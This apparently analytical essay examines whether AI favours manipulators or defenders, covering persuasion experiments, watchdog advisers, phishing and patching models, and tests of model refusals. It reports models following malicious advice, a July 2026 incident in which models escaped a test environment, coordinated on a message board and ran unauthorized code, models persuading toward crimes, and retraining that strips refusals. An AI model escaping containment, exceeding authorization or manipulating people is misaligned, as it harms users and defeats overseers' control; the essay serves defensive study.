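The truth also had a large advantage in what people chose to tell others. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the models argued against the theories, the share of participants willing to post in favor of them fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theories raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model was used. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can hurt their reputation. If so,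 a lie could change many private beliefs and still spread poorly from person to person.

Corrections also worked well. After the conversations in favor of a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is close to complete protection, but the defender had several advantages. It spoke immediately after the manipulator, knew exactly what the manipulator had said, had the last word, and was helped by the researchers' disclosure. Speaking last may be an advantage in itself. Carro and colleagues avoided having debaters take turns because of evidence that judges favor the second speaker.

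### A second AI that advises the target

An AI that follows the conversation could give ordinary people some of these advantages. Researchers have run few experiments on this so far.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a program that monitors a chatbot and alerts the user when it seems to be using a manipulative tactic. In a trial with 150 people, those without alerts followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. Alerts that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 percent, for a q of 0.25. Three other versions had no significant effect, including one that gave the same timely alerts but added a step meant to make people think harder. With only about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or exaggerated a real one.

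*LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a similar idea, a second model that advises the user but cannot block or rewrite anything. The advice helped protect users in simulations and in a test with real people. The main difficulty was false alarms, which can make people too cautious about honest conversations.

The *AI Watchdog* trial, like the research on inoculation, suggests that people who recognize manipulation do not always resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* adds that a visible safeguard can make people feel safe continuing a conversation when the safest choice may be to leave. A defender that wins most exchanges could therefore still do harm if it encourages people to have many more exchanges.

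### Whether the adviser can be fooled

A protective AI also has to resist manipulation itself. If this ability improved automatically as models became more capable, the progress that produced better persuaders would also produce better defenders.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best offer in an online marketplace without falling for a scam, and pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, gave them either helpful or malicious advice. Without advice, each model solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered the average success rate by about 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by about 20.

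Robinson and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a model did a task on its own and how well it did under malicious advice (r = 0.28). They had only 18 pairings of a model with a type of task, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a model can clearly be both competent and gullible, so developers who want vigilant advisers will probably have to work on vigilance separately.

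The models could distinguish bad advice from good but often didn't use that ability when choosing what to do. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

The same pattern appeared in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and communicated through an improvised message board. One model reasoned that it should not attack an outside company's systems. After another posted "GO" and set an artificial six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorization and ran unauthorized code. Fraudsters also commonly use false authority and false urgency against people.

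Robinson and colleagues designed a safeguard that keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The system then updates its trust in the adviser:

new trust = old trust + ½ × |v| × (p − old trust)

Here v is the rating of the recommended action, and p is the probability that the adviser is helpful, given that rating and the old level of trust. When the recommendation differs from the system's own choice, the system follows it only if its trust in the adviser exceeds its estimate of its own success rate.

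This safeguard recovered about 36 of the 41 percentage points lost to malicious advice. Simply telling the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18. The safeguard checks the requested action instead of the message, like a company's rule of calling back to confirm payments.

Protection again made good advice less useful. With helpful advisers, the safeguard lowered success by 17 percentage points and the simple warning by 16, which removed most of the advice's benefit. This happens because, under the formula, a system can ignore advice that is probably good. Suppose a system that solves 70 percent of tasks alone starts with a trust of 0.5 and rates a recommendation at 0.5. Then p is 0.75, but trust rises only to about 0.56, which is still below 0.7, so the system ignores the advice.

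## Whether persuasion has diminishing returns

The balance between manipulators and defenders matters less if extra investment gains the manipulator little. In the contest success function, that gain depends on how fast F(A, D) rises with A while D stays the same. Recent experiments have measured part of that curve, mostly for a single conversation between one AI and one person, where it seems to flatten. But AI makes it cheap to hold many more conversations, and the returns from adding conversations may diminish much more slowly.

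### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, though AI labels have made little difference in other experiments. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

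The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best four in most groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten proposals that everyone argued for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

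| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead is based only on the AI conversations from the coaching experiment, while the others are based on the AI's average across all three experiments. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

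Extra investment in coaching people can make them only slightly more persuasive. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Allowing for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the AI.

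In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (about 7 pence), while the AI increased it by 21.3 points (about 21 pence).

### What another claim is worth

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. This version only tied the coached debaters, whereas the unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better.

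The restriction also reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, which accounted for 89 percent of the variation between groups. With a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount. As a rough illustration, the following formula matches the two versions of the AI if claims explain the whole difference between them:

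effect = 9.7 + 2.6 × log₂(n / 12)

Going from 12 claims in a conversation to 24 adds 2.6 points, as does going from 24 to 48. The 13th claim adds about 0.3 points, but the 38th adds only about 0.1. Moving people by 20 points would take about 190 claims, or nearly 10,000 words at the AI's usual density of claims. An AI could write that much for very little money, but few people would read it.

The formula may exaggerate the importance of claims, because the restriction also changed the speed and length of the AI's replies. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader. If that is the main reason, an AI that knew the reader well could have the same effect with fewer claims.

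Telling a model to persuade people with facts and evidence doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), this instruction seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points.

Getting people to act may also require different strategies from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested eight strategies for persuading people to sign real petitions. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The logarithmic curve describes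 changes in stated opinion, so it may not apply to a fraudster who wants a bank transfer.

### Bigger models and better training

An attacker can also invest in the model itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different improvements contribute to a model's persuasiveness, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in the United Kingdom.

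| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
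| Personalizing the arguments | 0.4 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |

The return on computing power is also logarithmic, since each tenfold increase adds the same 1.6 points. That is a poor return for an attacker who has to pay for the computing power. But if developers increase computing power tenfold every few years for other reasons, persuasion will keep improving by the same amount each time.

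The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to people. That difference had a larger effect on persuasion than a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training can also be cheap. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using those predictions raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o. Diminishing returns to size therefore make it easier for attackers with small budgets to catch up, and restricting access to the largest models would not stop them.

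The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. About 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, against 16 percent for the average combination.

The evidence for a ceiling is stronger for single messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short political messages written by 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Larger models were more persuasive, apparently because they more reliably wrote coherent, on-topic text that argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already had perfect scores on these basics, so making them larger could not improve their messages in that way. A model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers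 that training sets) was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably at least 40 times as large.

Conversation probably leaves more room for improvement, because a model can answer objections and keep adding claims. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than one generic message, but the much larger 2025 experiments found an advantage for conversation with both models tested.

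Models have also become more persuasive since then. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including campaign ads. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer models did better than the ads. For example, they raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. But the newer models also wrote more than twice as much per conversation (a median of 614 words, up from fewer than 300), which may explain part of the improvement.

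### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

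More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 experiments on models and training, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's effect remained after five weeks. The experiments differ too much to combine into a precise curve, but they suggest that most of the fading happens early. If an effect shrank by 60 percent every month, only 1 percent would remain after five months, whereas about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

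The fading of persuasive effects seriously limits an attacker who wants to change opinions permanently. It doesn't protect people who act immediately, for example by transferring money. A political campaign could also leave less time for fading by holding its conversations in the last few days before a vote, although its rivals will be competing for the same voters then.

### The price of an audience

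The researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, but a real manipulator has to find an audience and keep its attention. Chen and colleagues tried to account for this when they estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 for a chatbot and about $100 for ordinary video ads.

For the higher chatbot figure, they spent about $200 on Meta ads inviting people to talk with a chatbot. This produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their experiment, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one more voter, which costs $74. Recruiting people through a survey website cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per voter persuaded.

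The comparison with video ads depends almost entirely on how well an ad is assumed to work in real life, relative to an experiment in which people have to watch it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14 percent and whose lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest because field experiments usually find tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident. At $50 per thousand views, this gives a cost of $100 per voter, whereas the median would have given about $7. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, even though the people who talked with it through the Meta ads seemed less engaged than those in the experiment. The estimates therefore don't show that AI is cheaper than advertising.

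Recruiting people to persuade also has diminishing returns, because an attacker who has used up the cheapest recruits has to pay more for the next ones. The survey website had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to gain about 5,500 votes. When Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta $1 to talk with the chatbot, 8,253 saw the ad and 73 sent at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes.

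Campaign experiments also suggest that real audiences are hard to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contacting voters had an average effect of zero on their choice of candidate. Nine new experiments by Kalla and Broockman gave the same average. One exception was contact long before election day, which seemed to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded.

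The other exception was that contact could work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In a brief on this research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that early experiments helped one organization choose whom to contact, which gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state. Using AI to choose whom to contact might add more than personalizing its arguments, which has added little so far.

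Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect these limits to last. They think most people will still see little political news when AI is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass political conversion, but it is less relevant to fraud, where an attacker can profit by deceiving one target in ten thousand.

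### Offense without a defender

In the experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, nobody answered the AI's arguments, checked its claims or warned participants about it. Participants' own doubts were the only defense, so the experiments measured F(A, 0), the attacker's success when the defender invests nothing. They can't show whether the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their investment. The near-zero effects of real campaigns may be partly due to opposition, since most voters in a general election hear from both sides.

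A defender could change the shape of the curve as well as its height. An honest opponent protected most people in the AI debates, but each debate covered one question. Answering 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would be much harder. Even if an AI checked every claim instantly, the person would still have to read the corrections.

People's own doubts were a weak defense against inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). So if nobody else checks the claims, their accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and deploys the AI.

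In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts and evidence. The advantage of lying is probably that a liar never runs out of claims, while an honest persuader eventually runs out of relevant facts. On a logarithmic curve, that advantage shrinks as the conversation gets longer, because each extra claim adds less.

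### A better persuader, more conversations or more time

A manipulator can use extra investment to make each conversation more persuasive, hold more conversations, or spend more time with each person. Most of the evidence for diminishing returns is about making each conversation more persuasive. Persuasiveness rises logarithmically with model size and with the number of claims, and even the best combination of methods in the 2025 experiments was only 69 percent more persuasive than the average one.

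Returns diminish much less as the number of conversations grows. A manipulator who reaches twice as many equally persuadable people persuades twice as many. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In the test on Meta, fewer than 1 percent of the people who saw the ad had a real conversation with the chatbot. If that share rose to 9 percent, the chatbot would gain ten times as many votes without becoming more persuasive.

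The main limit on this kind of growth is the number of people willing to talk. Hundreds of millions already use general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that controls a popular one could reach them without buying ads, which most other manipulators would have to do. This makes it important for defenders to control who can reach people, for example by blocking fake accounts.

Much less is known about spending more time with each person. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of any effect remains a month later. With monthly conversations, the total effect is 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at

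10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

Repetition then adds at most two thirds to the effect of one conversation. If conversations were weekly, the effect faded at the same rate, and every conversation still added 10 points, the total would level off at about 52 points. Later conversations would probably add less once the AI has used its best arguments.

Trust could make the returns to time increase, at least for a while. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form relationships with them. If so, later conversations might change users' minds more than earlier ones. Experiments in which strangers talk only once cannot detect this.

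*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help show whether persuasion has diminishing returns. In the study, 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each conversation how much they thought their opinions had changed. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. A manipulator who has to recruit strangers would have the same trouble keeping them, but the maker of an AI companion would not, because its users already come back by choice.

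## Whether defenders will invest enough and deploy in time

Doubling both sides' investments can help the defender only if the defender actually doubles its own. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models compare outcomes at given levels of spending, but leave out why either side would spend that much and how long a new defense takes to reach the people who need it. Software security is a test case because AI has already made both attackers and defenders much better at finding flaws.

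### What a defender loses by standing still

In Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, an attacker sends N messages to an organization's staff. The attacker wins if at least one person falls for a message and nobody reports any of them, because a single report lets the security team find and block the rest. Let c be the chance that a message fools its reader, h the chance that a person reports it, and m the chance that software flags it. Then

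chance that someone falls for a message = 1 − (1 − c)^N

chance that nobody and nothing raises the alarm = [(1 − h)(1 − m)]^N

An attacker's chance of succeeding undetected is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of avoiding detection. Sending more messages raises the first chance and lowers the second, so the chance of undetected success rises to a peak and then falls.

| Case | c | h | m | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected success |
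|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing without AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a skilled human | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| The same, with a much better detector | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

The defender has to make its software 25 times as likely to catch each message just to get back to where it started. With smaller improvements against the same AI-written messages, the attacker's best campaign succeeds about 63 percent of the time if the software catches 5 percent of messages, and 49 percent if it catches 10 percent. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that a 25 percent catch rate may be too optimistic.

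An organization that doesn't buy the better detector still faces the 84 percent. If half of organizations buy it and attackers choose the best number of messages for each organization, the average across all of them is 56 percent, twice what it was before either side improved.

Lohn and Jackson think people may overestimate AI's effect on organizations that already face skilled attackers, since a person can write nine good messages by hand. The bigger change is for organizations that were never worth that effort, because AI can write nine good messages to each of them too.

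Defense is also easier in the model than against most manipulation. Staff share a security team, but strangers who receive the same scam usually don't. If nine unconnected people each have a 30 percent chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 96 percent.

### Writing patches and installing them

Once a software flaw becomes public, attackers try to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) before defenders write and install a patch. Lohn and Jackson consider only the 22 percent of flaws that become public before a patch is ready. They estimate the share of systems that attackers can exploit by multiplying the share without the patch by the chance that an exploit exists. They assume a typical patch reaches half of systems in about 100 days, so the share still without it t days after its release is e^(−t/144).

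With these figures, the share of exploitable systems peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year. If developers wrote every patch instantly, the peak would fall only to about 36 percent. If organizations installed patches five times as fast, the peak would fall to about 28 percent, and less than 1 percent of systems would be exploitable after a year.

Faster attackers make a larger difference. If every flaw had an exploit from the first day, about 78 percent of systems would be exploitable on day 55. Installing patches five times as fast would cut that share to about 37 percent.

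AI that writes patches therefore shortens the less important delay. Installation is harder to speed up, because organizations can't always take a system offline and often want proof that an update won't disrupt their work.

### The record of 2026

The number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled, but the share that attackers exploited hardly changed, so the number of exploited flaws grew. By mid-November, attackers had exploited 1,363 of the flaws recorded in 2026, or about 1.4 percent, according to figures in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Flaws found by AI seem about as likely to be exploited as the rest. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 percent.

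Other counts differ on how much exploitation grew. The Next Web reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost unchanged from 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. But Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the yearly rate. The total number of recorded flaws is an even poorer guide to danger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that part of its growth comes from databases adding old records.

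By VulnCheck's count, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The two medians describe different sets of flaws, and Moody's used data from February. But unless patching has sped up since, the typical attack may now come before the typical patch.

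Defenders have fallen furthest behind in fixing what AI finds. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. By November 2 the project had produced 37,966 findings, most of which nobody outside the project had seen. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws as reported to the software's maintainers and only 217 as fixed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since September 8.

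These figures understate the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers had patched, out of 5,087 reported. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, 629 is only about 12 percent of those reported.

People have to check each finding before anyone can fix it, which is slow. By October 8, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from its scans of open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for all findings, leaving them to do the checking. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic about curl, curl's developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, while nine were still pending.

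### Early days, saturation or a bottleneck

Greig reports that Google's researchers saw no flood of zero-days in 2026. They attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws, often already patched, into working attacks. If 2026 were simply the offensive phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, attackers should have been collecting more zero-days, though they may hold some that nobody has noticed.

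One sign of saturation is that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. But similar models could find the same flaws long before they had found most of the existing flaws, and the project's total was still growing by thousands.

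A bottleneck seems to be the best explanation. The software model assumes that finding a flaw removes it, but in 2026 many of the flaws that defenders found had not yet been fixed. The earlier extension of the model for imperfect patches can represent this if q is the chance that a flaw the defender has found is also fixed. At 12 percent, q is so low that the attacker would gain from growth until both sides had found every flaw. Nearly two thirds of the public entries in the ledger were less than two months old at the time, so q should rise as maintainers work through the reports, though searching harder won't raise it.

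The bottleneck also matters when both sides find the same flaw, because the attacker can use it until the defender fixes it. Anthropic no longer expects flaws to stay private for months, so from January 2027 it will give developers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for others. It has promised more time for software that is hard to update. A shorter deadline pushes developers to fix flaws sooner, but attackers can read about any flaw that is still unfixed when the deadline passes.

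Disclosing a software flaw can hurt defenders who are slow to install the patch. In early 2026 an AI agent run by security researchers found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Customers who updated immediately were protected, but Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within a week.

### Defenders who were not worth attacking

Many organizations would not benefit much from better AI tools, because they don't use the defenses they already have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organizations. They rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the previous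 year.

Large companies can also be slow to deploy defenses. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The credit-reporting company Equifax began patching at once but missed an old application. Attackers got in through it two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, and Equifax had not acted on it.

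*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that spending little on security may have been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, so most vulnerable organizations escaped attention. Suppose an attack on a small company takes $10,000 of expert labor and has a 5 percent chance of yielding $50,000. Its expected return is $2,500, so nobody tries. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses haven't changed.

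The paper predicts that these organizations will invest more only after serious damage, as they have in the past. The average defender could then improve while a large group falls further behind, and attackers can choose to target that group.

Most people are in a similar position with manipulation. Few have ever been worth a week of a skilled fraudster's full attention, so few have needed defenses against it. Their past safety is poor evidence that they will be safe when that attention costs a few cents. They also have no security department to learn from the first attack, and that attack may take all their savings before they learn how to protect them.

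### What each side stands to gain

A simple contest model shows how stakes affect spending. Suppose the attacker succeeds with probability A / (A + D), gains V from success, and costs the defender L. Each side chooses its own spending, taking the other's as given:

the attacker maximizes V × A / (A + D) − A

the defender minimizes L × A / (A + D) + D

Each stops when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. For the attacker this happens when V × D = (A + D)², and for the defender when L × A = (A + D)². Both hold at once only if V × D = L × A, so

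D / A = L / V

attacker's chance of success = V / (V + L)

If a fraud is worth $1,000 to the fraudster and would do the victim $3,000 of harm, including lost time and distress, the fraudster spends $187.50, the victim spends $562.50, and the fraud succeeds 25 percent of the time. If two thirds of that $3,000 harm falls on other people instead, the victim considers only their own $1,000 loss, each side spends $250, and the fraud succeeds half the time.

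Under this formula, growth by itself favors neither side. If AI makes each dollar ten times as effective for both the fraudster and the defender, the fraud still succeeds 25 percent of the time. If only the fraudster uses AI, the rate rises to 77 percent, even after both sides adjust their spending. A defender who adopts new tools late could therefore lose a great deal, even where equal growth on both sides would do no harm.

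An attack can do much more harm than the attacker gains. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread from computer to computer and caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its victims paid about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. If one decision-maker had faced the whole loss, almost any amount spent on installing the patch would have been worthwhile. But thousands of organizations each faced a small part of the loss, and none had to pay for infections it passed on.

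People can underinvest in defenses against manipulation because some of the benefit goes to others. Someone who reports a fraudulent number protects the next person the fraudster would have called, and someone who secures their account protects friends who would have trusted messages from it. Suppose a tool costs $12 a year and saves its user $8 in expected losses and other people $20. The total benefit is $28, but a person who considers only their own losses won't buy it. However, if a defense merely sends the fraudster to someone else, people may spend more on it than it is worth to society.

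Voters have even less reason to invest in defense than fraud victims do. A fraud victim usually loses at least as much as the fraudster gains, but one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who is misled about a tax policy bears almost none of the consequences. If a campaign values the vote at $50 and being right about the policy is worth $5 to the voter, the formula gives the campaign a 91 percent chance of success. Real campaigns succeed far less often, partly because a rival that values the same vote highly will pay to answer them. This protects voters where two well-funded sides compete, but less so in a local election or on an issue that only one side cares about.

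### How defenses spread

Individuals have weak incentives to protect themselves and one another, so a defense may achieve more if fewer people have to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe made this point about fixes that a website's owner can apply for everyone.

| How it spreads | Example | Who has to act | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person by person | Training, a personal AI adviser | Every individual | People who never adopt it |
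| By platform | A message filter, a delay on bank transfers | A few companies | People reached through other channels |
| At the source | A model that refuses to manipulate | AI developers | Targets of people using other models |

Suppose a personal adviser stops 90 percent of manipulation but only 20 percent of people use it. If everyone is equally at risk, it prevents 18 percent of the manipulation that would otherwise succeed. It would probably prevent less, because people who install such a tool are likely to be careful already. A platform filter that stops only half of attempts does so for everyone on the platform, including people who have never thought about manipulation.

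A platform can also connect strangers, which gives them something like the shared alarm in Lohn and Jackson's phishing model. Suppose AI-written scam messages fool 30 percent of readers, 0.5 percent of recipients report them, and one report lets the platform remove the rest. The scammer then reaches 199 people on average before the alarm and fools about 60. If software also flags each message 25 percent of the time, the scammer reaches about three people and fools about one. Sending a million messages instead of a thousand would then gain the scammer almost nothing.

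The scammer can still start again with a new account and a new story, so the platform has to make new accounts expensive or hard to get. Once someone reports one message, the platform also has to recognize the scammer's other messages, which is harder if AI has worded each one differently.

Platforms also respond to what they themselves stand to lose. If users bear all the losses from fraud, L is small for the company that could prevent the fraud most cheaply. Making banks or platforms pay part of the losses would raise their L without requiring millions of people to change their habits, though it would also give them a reason to block more genuine messages and payments.

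### What models refuse to do

AI developers can act even earlier, by training models to refuse to write manipulative messages. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tests whether models refuse. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave models 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions about dessert to encouragement of kidnapping, and told them to persuade a simulated user of each one. A separate model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Because the test measures willingness to persuade instead of success, it doesn't require exposing real people to arguments for harmful acts such as terrorism.

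In August 2025, many leading models would try to persuade someone to commit even a serious crime when asked to. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in around 30 percent of the most clearly harmful cases. Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, so their developers seem to have overlooked requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

The results had diverged by February 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with 35 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate fell to 75 percent when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, including one that described the task as a research study. It fell to about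 25 percent when they let the model reason for longer, which made no difference for the other two. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the comparison shows that models can be made to refuse and that better models don't do so automatically.

Model refusals prevent only some manipulation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused just 15 to 20 percent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control. A fraudster also doesn't need to mention fraud when asking a model for help, because a bank could legitimately send the same polite message asking a customer to confirm a payment.

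People can also remove the safeguards. In the 2025 tests, ordinary GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 percent of requests on the clearly harmful topics, but after further training on harmful examples it almost never refused. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and many comply without retraining. In a small replication, Begmuratov gave four open-weight models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and they tried to persuade in 85 to 100 percent of cases. Small models have been about as persuasive as much larger ones in single messages, so a manipulator who switches to a small model may lose little persuasive power.

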